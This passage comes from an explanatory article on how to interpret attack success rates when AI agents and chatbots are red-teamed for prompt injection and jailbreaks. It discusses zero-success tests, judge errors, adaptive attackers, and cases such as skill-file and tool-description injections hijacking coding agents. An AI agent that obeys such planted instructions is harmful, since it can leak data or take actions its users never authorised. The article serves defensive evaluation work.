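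Letting participants decide which attempts to submit for judging, as the 2026 competition did, reduces the number of false successes. At a hypothetical false positive rate of 2%, judging all 271,588 attempts would have produced about 5,300 false successes, while judging only the submissions would have produced about 1,200. The competition's use of two judges in most scenarios should reduce the number further, because both had to rule an attack successful.

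A judge that overcounts successes can still show that an attack success rate is low. Haiku 4.5, the judge in Anthropic's 2025 browser test, missed almost no successes, so the true rates were probably no higher than the reported ones, apart from chance. The reported rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%. Some or even most of the counted successes could be false alarms, but that doesn't matter to a customer who only wants to know whether the rate was low in that test.

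### What a report has to state

A report should give the number of successes and attempts, not only a percentage. It should also state how many scenarios there were and how many attempts the attacker had in each. With these counts, readers can calculate confidence limits themselves.

An attack success rate is also misleading unless readers know where the attacks came from and whether the attacker could revise them. Anthropic's coding test used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. A version of Shade trained against earlier models succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

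The report has to identify the model that actually responded, which may not be the model under test. In the test with the older version of Shade, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time. But a filter meant to stop misuse for hacking had sent 95% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% therefore fairly describes the product in that configuration, but not Fable 5.1 itself.

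A report can state its settings incorrectly. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because the default setting for the newest Claude models had changed. Anthropic corrected this in the Fable 5.1 card. Outsiders would have had trouble spotting the error from the percentages alone.

A report should state the judge's exact rule for success, whether the judge was a program, model or person, and how often it was wrong on each model tested. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies of jailbreaks often define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They ran new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyze. A table listing attempts, successes, refusals and errors for each scenario would solve much of this problem, because readers could use it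 to calculate whichever rate they needed. For most of these tests, the table would fit on a page or two, and it wouldn't reveal any attack text.

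## What does a success rate of zero prove?

In the summer of 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and never succeeded. Anthropic had commissioned the test and reported the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post explaining why an automatic filter, rather than the user, would now approve the agent's actions.

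Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as stealing data or making a fraudulent payment. Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the percentages Anthropic published and the counts they imply.

| Agent and setting | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
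|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode (each of three models) | 720 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Code without auto mode (three models together) | 2,160 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Codex with Auto-review, its own automatic filter | 720 | 42 | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access and no filter | 720 | 137 | 19.03% |

The Codex figures may have been out of date when they were published, because OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser with its own software, so neither had the protections in its developer's browser extension.

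The zero is weak evidence that auto mode itself stops attacks. With auto mode off, attacks on the three Claude models succeeded only about twice in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that two successes would both occur in the runs without it. In other tests that Anthropic describes in the same post, auto mode did let some things through. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study comparing it with human reviewers. Even after Anthropic had strengthened it, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into real coding sessions. Those tests measured auto mode alone, while an attack in the Trajectory Labs test also had to get past the model.

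### The highest rate that fits a clean result

All 720 attacks on an agent can fail even if the true success rate is above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 0.1%, 720 attempts would all fail nearly half the time, so a result of zero successes can't rule that rate out. The same result would occur in fewer than one test in a thousand if the true rate were 1%.

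The usual 95% confidence limit is the rate at which a clean result has only a 2.5% chance of happening:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 720 attempts, the limit is 0.51%, or about one success in 200. (The 2.5% belongs to a two-sided interval. A one-sided limit uses 5% instead and gives 0.42%, which is close to the common shortcut of dividing 3 by n.)

But the ten runs of a scenario share the same task and the same attack. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the other nine runs add almost no information. The test then effectively contains 72 observations instead of 720, and the upper limit rises tenfold to 5.0%.

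The right figure probably lies between the two. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) borrows a correction from survey statistics. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the tester divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. ρ is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. The table shows the result for 720 attempts, with ten runs per scenario.

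| Correlation between runs | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 1.0% |
| 0.35 | 173 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 72 | 5.0% |

Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation. A bigger problem is that the correlation can't be estimated from a test with no successes, because every run has the same result whether or not the runs are correlated. The estimate has to come from another test. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, which also had ten attempts per scenario, about 48 successes fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios, which implies a correlation of at least 0.35. If the runs in the Trajectory Labs test were similarly correlated, the limit would be about 2%.

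None of these limits covers attacks unlike the ones in the test. The calculation treats the attempts as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the success rate in that pool. A test that contains only email attacks puts no limit on the success rate of attacks in calendar invitations, however many emails it includes. Kaur argues mathematically that if failures happen only with a kind of input that the test rarely or never contains, an agent can pass the test perfectly and still fail almost all the time in use.

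### A later result from outside the test

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* later reported that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode. His attack came from outside the test set, and he ran each of three variants only five times.

With three successes in five runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 15% to 95%. Rehberger calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. But even 15% is far above every limit in the table, so chance doesn't explain the difference between his result and Trajectory Labs'.

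When Rehberger reported the attack, Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic had also acknowledged in its original post that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and had advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its reply to Rehberger is harder to reconcile with a remark that Willison quotes from Anthropic's Cat Wu, who said shortly before the post came out that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison responded to the post by asking for more independent confirmation.

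Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured the average success rate of 72 attacks, while Rehberger measured the success rate of one attack that he had presumably worked on until it succeeded. Suppose Trajectory Labs had included his attack as a 73rd scenario, and it had worked in seven of ten runs. The overall rate would have been seven in 730, or about 1%, which is above the limit for independent attempts but well below the 5% limit for 72 observations. The 5% was a reasonable limit on the average, but a customer who read it as the chance that any given attack would work could be badly wrong, especially since real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

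### How much evidence a clean result provides

A confidence limit bounds the rates that fit a result. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief that a system is safe, a question closer to the decision a company has to make.

Kaur compares two possibilities. In one, the system fails at an unacceptable rate, p_u. In the other, it fails at an acceptable rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u because developers often claim improvements of about that size. The likelihood ratio divides the chance of a clean result from the unsafe system by the chance of one from the safe system:

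likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly a clean result favors the safe system. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for chatbots.

| Unsafe and safe failure rates | Chance of a clean result if unsafe | Chance of a clean result if safe | Likelihood ratio |
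|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 |

How much a clean result on 520 prompts proves depends on the failure rate that the tester is worried about. An unsafe system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result would be surprising. Someone who started with even odds that the system was unsafe would lower that probability to about 7%. If unsafe systems fail only 0.1% of the time, most of them would pass, and the same person would still think there was a 44% chance that the system was unsafe.

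Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. When failures are fairly common, a result with no failures can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. In the 1% comparison, even one failure in 520 prompts would suggest that the system is the safer one, because the riskier one would be expected to fail several times. In the 0.1% comparison, one failure suggests that the system is the riskier one, and is stronger evidence than a result with no failures.

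Testers need more prompts when failures are rarer. For a test with no failures to raise the odds that a system is safe tenfold, a tester needs 458 independent prompts at a failure rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The increase required depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, would need a hundredfold increase. That takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

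Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an example of the most a tester could feasibly run. Agent developers already run tests of that size, but by repeating a small number of scenarios. Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 and other models had 112,000 attempts but only 40 scenarios. The formula requires independent trials, which are much harder to obtain than attempts.

In the Trajectory Labs test, if the 720 attempts per model were independent, zero successes would be about 38 times as likely at a true attack success rate of 0.5% as at 1%. If they amounted to only 72 independent observations, zero successes would be 1.4 times as likely, which is hardly evidence for the lower rate.

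### Whether the test could have found a failure

A clean result is useful only if an unsafe system would probably have failed the test. Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with two properties of the test: how often it makes an unsafe system fail, and how often it makes an acceptable one fail.

Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable agent as against an unsafe one. For a passive test in which unsafe agents fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable agents on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence. But if the team would break 85% of acceptable agents, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable agent. If it would break both kinds equally often, a failed attack is no evidence either way. An attack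 success rate reported for one system doesn't show which of these cases applies.

Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the test on a system with a known weakness to see whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, finding nothing in another system is uninformative. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models that could be used this way but almost never report the results.

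The Codex runs are a partial control for the Trajectory Labs test. The attacks succeeded 137 times against Codex with full access, so they could hijack a modern agent. The comparison between the two products is also fairly solid. If Claude Code had been as vulnerable as Codex with Auto-review, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would have been only about 1%, even with just 72 independent observations. But attackers had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that isn't in the published results. The success rate against Opus 4.7 would be a better control, because it would show how well the attacks worked on the model they were made for.

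Without a control, a zero may reflect a broken attacker. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist planted instructions, reports a test of its trained model against PISmith, an automated attacker that learns from its successes. PISmith received no signal to learn from, so it could not improve. The researchers left the zero out of their robustness results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

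An attacking model can also do badly because it refuses to write attacks. *MetaPI* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models to write attacks, found that a GPT model succeeded as an attacker only 29% of the time because its safety training led it to refuse. A tester who used only that model would have underestimated how vulnerable the target was.

Even when the attacker works, a low success rate may be credited to the wrong part of the system. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on several models. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any defense added to that model would appear to work. The comparison between Claude Code with and without auto mode has the same problem.

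Kaur's formula assumes that trials are approximately independent, which fits adaptive testing poorly. In Kaur's view, an attacker who makes 100 attempts, revising each after the last one fails, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different attacker, or at least a different random seed, and carrying nothing over. By this standard, an adaptive test with no successes in 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios contains at most 40 trials instead of 8,000. With 40 trials, the upper limit on the share of scenarios that such an attacker could break is 8.8%. That limit is high, but each trial is a much more demanding test than a single attempt. Kaur leaves open how well adaptive testing can detect very rare failures.

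### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The Trajectory Labs test used a fixed set of attacks against the models in Anthropic's published results. The attacks had been adapted to Opus 4.7, but nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 or auto mode responded. Research on defenses has repeatedly found that a near-zero success rate on such a test can rise well above zero once the attacker is able to adapt.

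The best-known example is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which reexamined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defense, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

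Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets and, in some cases, information that an outsider wouldn't have, such as a filter's confidence scores, because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. They also organized a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, an automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The automated attacker's failures in nearly a third of those cases therefore didn't show that the defenses were secure. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defense robust and can at most show that strong attempts to break it failed.

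Later studies found the same problem with much weaker attackers. Ma and colleagues allowed theirs only six rounds of revision per target, and it learned only whether each attempt had worked. The filter PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same filter, the rate rose from zero to 4.6%. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against PIGuard under different conditions, so even an adaptive test gives only the success rate of the attacker used, not a true rate for the defense.

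*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on a small open-weight model succeeded up to 50% of the time, despite defenses that had done well against fixed attacks. *MetaPI* found that several defenses with near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo were inadequate against adaptive attacks, and that no defense it tested combined strong security with good performance on ordinary tasks.

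The adaptive rate isn't always higher. In some of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, mainly those against weak defenses, the fixed attack succeeded more often because the adaptive attacker had to produce something different from the attacks it started with. A real attacker could use whichever worked best, so a tester who runs both kinds of test should report both results.

The measured success rate also depends on the adaptive attacker's skill. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. Attacks developed on small open-weight models succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers then had models develop attacks against GPT-5 directly, looking for ones that would work across many tasks. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 0.4% of runs succeeded. With GPT-5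 as the attacker, 4.7% of runs succeeded, and at least one of four independent attempts worked on 30% of the pairs. A developer who had stopped after either of the first two tests would have reported a rate close to zero.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, found actual success rates of zero that disappeared in this way. Fixed tests had become easy for the best models by then, and the researchers asked whether the problem had been solved. They built 100 scenarios and had four Gemini models of increasing ability attack several targets, with up to 150 attempts per scenario.

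Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest target, resisted the three weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios, though other results in the same study put its resistance to one of them at 99.1%. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 100 gives an upper limit of 3.6% on the attack success rate. If all 15,000 possible attempts were treated as independent, the limit would be 0.02%. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full budget of 320. The 3.6% limit was a fair estimate for the weaker attackers, but it didn't apply to a stronger one.

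These figures measure how often a model follows planted instructions, so they don't mean that attackers could do serious harm in a third of cases. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini. They also made the attacker's goal a random, usually harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about tutoring, so that the results wouldn't depend on whether the model recognizes a dangerous action. A model that obeys a harmless instruction might still refuse to send out a password. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to harm.

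Some defenses give a better reason to expect a low success rate than a sample of failed attacks does. They restrict what the agent can do after reading hostile text, rather than trying to recognize the text. Ma and colleagues found that several of these held up well against their adaptive attacker. Two of them, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from and stop untrusted text from determining consequential actions, so rewording the attack makes no difference if the rules are correct. Ma and three of the coauthors also developed ROPE. This kind of protection can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks, and CaMeL caused the largest loss of performance for four of the five models. The protection also depends on someone writing the rules correctly for each kind of task, so a tester has to check the rules and the software that enforces them, as well as try attacks.

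## When can two success rates be compared?

A stronger attacker can raise a success rate from near zero to a high one, so two agents' published rates may differ only because one agent was attacked harder. Chouldechova and colleagues use ideas from medicine and the social sciences to explain when a comparison is justified. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, researchers have to generalize to other patients and decide how much survival matters relative to side effects and cost. They would not compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare attack success rates often make this kind of mistake.

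### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify the attackers' goals and how common each goal is, the rule for success, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. The researchers call this specification a probabilistic threat model. In practice, the tester uses a short list of goals instead of the full range and an imperfect judge instead of the rule, so the estimate can be wrong even in a very large test.

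A comparison of two success rates has to meet two conditions. The underlying probabilities must mean the same thing ("conceptual coherence"), and the measured rates must estimate them accurately ("measurement validity"). Running the same test on both systems doesn't guarantee this, since one developer may have trained its model on the attacks. Results from different tests can also be comparable. Someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs separate tests in English and French, but can compare the results if both tests apply the same definition.

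### One output compared with 392

In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight chatbot. They reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an existing one.

For their own method, they collected eight outputs under each of 49 settings, or 392 outputs per request. A scoring model picked the most promising output, and the method got credit if a judge then found it harmful. For the existing method, they produced 500 successive versions of each request and collected a single output, from the last version. If we ignore the scoring model's mistakes, which Chouldechova and colleagues found made only a modest difference, the two rates estimate these quantities for a randomly chosen request:

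existing method: P(the one output succeeds)

new method: P(at least one of 392 outputs succeeds)

The second probability can be far higher than the first, even for the same method. A 0.56% chance of success per output, on every request, would be enough to produce the reported 89%.

The 31% is just as hard to convert to a rate over 392 outputs, because the result depends on how the successes were spread across requests. If the existing method always worked on 31% of requests and never on the others, the rate would still be 31%, but if every output had a 31% chance of working on every request, it would be almost 100%. The published figures therefore don't show which method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest collecting outputs from 392 of the existing method's 500 versions, which would give both methods the same number of attempts.

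Two studies can also use the same name for different quantities. Some researchers use "top-1" for a rate that allows a different attack for each goal, and others use it for the rate of the single attack that does best across all goals. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

### Equally safe systems with different scores

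Even when two rates estimate the same quantity, the judge's errors can make equally vulnerable systems appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The table shows the counts this implies for 1,000 attacks on each system.

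| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge reported | 380 | 450 |
| Failures that the judge reported as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Running more attacks would only make the false difference look more certain. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is the same for both systems.

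Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case where the choice of judge changed which of two models had the higher success rate. In a 2024 study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed simple rules, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested how much such choices can change a ranking of attack methods. They ran eight published methods against three small open-weight chatbots, with 50 harmful requests for each, and used three judges. The first counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which graded whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

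According to the phrase-matching judge, one method succeeded on 144 of 150 combinations of request and model, or 96.0%. The classifier counted 94 successes and the language model counted 4, or 2.7%. The method ranked first of eight with the first two judges and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its responses and found that 31 restated the request without refusing or helping. The language model wasn't always the strictest judge, since it counted 56 successes for another method where the classifier counted none. The researchers had no independent labels for individual responses, so they couldn't calculate how often each judge was wrong.

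Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, all three judges reported a success rate of zero. With 100 answers per request, the judges reported rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, and one researcher's informal review found a rate of about 42%. A jailbreak that scored 50% within 100 attempts on this test would therefore have done no better than repeating the unaltered requests. The researchers recommend testing unaltered requests with the same number of attempts as the attack.

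Their study has limits of its own. They didn't repeat the full experiment, and they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

### Giving every method the same number of attempts

In another of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts for two methods. The first method's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while the second's rose from 32% to 66%. But they also cut the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

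*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind PIPETTE) isolated the effect of the budget more cleanly by comparing 11 published methods under the same limit on calls to the target model. Every response counted as a call, including refusals and any responses a method used for practice. Each attack stopped at its first success, and the researchers calculated the success rate for every budget up to 100 calls.

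On Llama 3.1 8B, one method succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for another. Within 100 calls, the first method reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%. The first method's lead of 34 requests had become a deficit of nine. A deficit that small is less certain than the early lead, but the first method had clearly lost its advantage. Results for only one call budget would not have shown this change.

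Calls to the target are a sensible unit because every method needs them, outsiders can count them, and providers may suspend an account that makes too many suspicious ones. But they don't measure all the resources an attack uses. He and colleagues counted calls to helper models separately, and left out the price of each call and the time people spend writing attacks. They tested only single-turn attacks.

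Budgets are harder to define for agents. One run can involve dozens of model calls, so it makes more sense to count runs or planted messages than model calls. Success "within four attempts" can also involve very different amounts of work, because studies define an attempt differently. For Hofer and colleagues, each attempt is a new search for an attack followed by a test of the result. In other studies, it is one more run of a finished attack. Hofer and colleagues report their success rate over several attempts separately from the single-attempt rate.

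### From chatbots to agents

Most of these examples involve chatbots, many of them old or small, so their percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The reasoning still applies, because an attack's success rate against an agent also depends on the goals, the rule for success and the number of attempts. Checking tool calls with a program reduces some of the judge's errors, but testing agents involves more choices than testing chatbots.

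Success rates can differ because testers measure success at different points in the system. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) divides attacks on agents into four outcomes: the model refuses, it delivers only part of the malicious content, the agent software intercepts the action, or the attack gets through. If a model obeys 40 of 100 attacks and the software blocks 35 of the resulting actions, one tester could report a success rate of 40% by counting the attacks the model obeyed, while another could report 5% from the same runs by counting only the attacks that got through.

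Success rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing them across categories of harm, because the requests in one category may be easier than those in another. Likewise, if attacks succeed more often in a test's email scenarios than in its banking scenarios, the test's author may have written easier email scenarios. A comparison would mean more if the tasks and attacks in each category matched those that real users encounter.

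A tester also cannot estimate an agent's success rate by adjusting a chatbot's rate up or down. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three published methods against Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful requests, first in plain conversation and then with tools available, some of which were simulated. The table shows how the results changed.

| Method | Success rate without tools | Success rate with tools | Requests that succeeded only with tools | Requests that succeeded only without tools |
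|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| B | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| C | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Method B's overall success rate was only five percentage points higher with tools than in conversation, but the result differed for 74 of the 200 requests. A developer who fixed the failures found in conversation would have missed 42 that appeared only with tools. Dou and Yang used different judging instructions for different methods, so their figures can be used to compare the same method with and without tools, but not to compare methods with each other. They tested one small model, and some results might have changed if the same test were repeated. A second run without tools would show how many results change between identical runs.

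### Old attacks and new models

Comparisons over time are difficult because models, attacks and test environments all change. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) audited six papers on attacking agents that use a browser or a whole computer, and put their success rates at 42% to 98%. That range omits some lower figures he lists from the same papers, such as 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% for GPT-5.

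Saban wrote his own versions of the attacks from the papers' descriptions and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 using simulated websites. He reports no successes in 140 multi-step runs, which gives an upper limit of 2.6% on the success rate. Judging by his breakdown of the runs, four of the 140 contained no attack. He excluded a banking task because its stored answer had gone out of date. With that task included, there were two successes in 158 runs, and the agent had stopped early in both.

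At least one published rate, the 58.3% from one paper, is not comparable with Saban's zero because it counts agents that began to follow the attacker's instructions. The comparable figures from the same paper are the rates at which attackers fully achieved their goal, which ranged from 0% to 17% depending on the model.

Saban attributes most of the gap to wording. Software had optimized the text of some of the most successful attacks, and the papers mostly didn't release that text, so he had only hand-written approximations. To test this explanation, he ran an automated attacker 100 times, with at most five tries for each combination of task and starting attack, and it never succeeded. Saban argues that a success would have supported his explanation and that the failure supports it even more strongly, so the experiment could not have counted against it. Five tries are also very few for an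 automated attacker.

Better models could explain why none of the 140 attempts succeeded, even if the wording had been the same. Saban cites a browser test in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6, in which attacks succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.6 and 49.36% against Sonnet 4.5. If every attempt had a 1.29% chance of success, all 140 would fail about 16% of the time.

An experiment in Saban's appendix gives better evidence that models have improved. He tested agents on unchanged web pages from VPI-Bench, a public benchmark, so a poor reproduction can't explain the result. The agents took a step toward the attacker's goal in 6 of 50 runs (12%). The VPI-Bench paper had reported complete successes in 51% to 100% of cases with older Claude models, depending on the website. Saban's rate was much lower even though he used a looser definition of success.

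But Saban's hand-written attacks also seem to have been weak. They failed in all 65 of the main multi-step runs against Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than the Sonnet 4.5 that did so badly in Anthropic's test. Unless Sonnet 4 was much more robust than its successor, these attacks would have had a zero success rate against a vulnerable model too. Saban's software recorded some successes against older models on simpler tasks, but in nearly all of them the agent had stopped before finishing.

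Hand-written attacks can work elsewhere. In a separate test, Saban gave coding agents malicious "skill files", instructions that an agent loads before a task. One attack succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6. He reports an average of 33.3% across three attacks (40 successes in 120 runs), so the other two never worked. Against GPT-5.4, the best attack succeeded in 79 of 100 runs, and the average across six attacks was 66.8%.

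Saban concludes that developers have protected their models mainly against attacks in the browser. That may be right, but the coding test used different attacks and tasks from the browser test, and a language model judged the results. Saban chose the coding attacks from a set of 54, and that choice could matter a lot when one attack always works and two never do.

Newer models and weaker attacks therefore probably both contributed to the gap, but the audit can't show how much each did. Measuring that would require running the original attacks on the new models, or Saban's attacks on the old ones. Neither is possible for four of the six papers, because the researchers never released their optimized text and the models have since been retired.

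### A defense of rankings

A ranking can be reliable even when the individual rates are not. If a judge is equally lenient toward every model, or attackers know too much about every target, all the rates will be too high but the order may be correct.

Nguyen and colleagues' results support this for models, although their rankings of attack methods did not hold. Averaging across their eight methods gives the following success rates for the three chatbots.

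| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The rate for Llama 2 ranges from 10% to 45%, but all three judges put the models in the same order.

The 2026 indirect injection competition provides similar evidence for agents. Dziemian and colleagues report that the models' ranking was largely stable throughout the competition. It also broadly held when they reran a set of successful attacks on every model. Claude models were the least vulnerable, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, while open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models were generally more vulnerable. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the most vulnerable model in the competition but was less vulnerable than Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier in the reruns.

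The reruns aren't independent confirmation, because they used attacks from the same competition and tested each model on attacks developed against it as well as against the other models. But attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro made up only about 13% of the set, too few to explain why so many more attacks worked on it than on Claude Opus 4.5.

Their competition tested attacks planted in material that the agent reads as it works. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, found that the order can change completely when the same text is placed elsewhere. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, putting the text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. They kept the tasks, harness and success rule the same.

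The order reversed for 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 44.9%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's position in one ranking barely helped predict its position in the other. Attacks in tool outputs never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 18% to 41% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with average rates of 54.9% for outputs and 6.8% for descriptions.

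Sakib and colleagues used one main type of attack text, so other attacks might produce smaller reversals. A company that installs tools from strangers needs both rankings, but one that writes all its own tools may care only about the ranking for tool outputs, since outsiders can send it email but can't edit its tool descriptions.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A tester should first state exactly what the comparison is supposed to show. "Agent A is safer than agent B" is too vague to test. "Agent A is less likely than agent B to forward private files because of text in an incoming email" identifies the task, the forbidden action and where to place the attack. The statement should also specify whether the safeguards are on.

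Both agents should face equally demanding attackers, which doesn't always mean identical attacks. If the attacks all come from successful attempts against agent A, the test will probably be harder on A. The tester can instead use attacks developed on models outside the comparison, or let the same attacker adapt to each agent. In that second case, the attacker should get the same number of attempts and the same feedback for both agents. Results at several attempt limits would show whether one agent does better only against attackers who make few attempts.

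If the judge's error rates differ significantly between the agents, the tester should correct the success rates, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

Results for each scenario are also useful for comparing agents, because the same totals can be stronger or weaker evidence of a difference. Suppose attacks succeed in 13 of 40 scenarios against agent A and in 8 of the same 40 against agent B. If B's 8 are all among A's 13, the agents differ in five scenarios, and B does better in all of them. Equally robust agents would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, only about 6% of the time. If the two sets don't overlap, the agents differ in 21 scenarios, with B doing better in 13 and A in 8. Equally robust agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a difference.

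Finally, other people should be able to repeat the comparison when new models come out. Saban wants researchers to release their optimized attacks or the software that writes them, but this would also help real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues keep most of their attacks private and offer to run the full set on request, so a developer can add a new model to the comparison without seeing the attacks.

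## Do red-team results predict failures in everyday use?

Customers care more about what happens when people use agents for real work than about which agent did better in a fair test. A red-team result might help them predict which agent will be safer, what kinds of failure will occur, or how often failures will happen. The evidence is weakest for predicting failure rates.

### From a success rate to a number of hijacks

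The number of hijacks depends on how often an agent meets an attack as well as on how often attacks succeed:

expected hijacks = sessions × share of sessions that meet an attack × success rate

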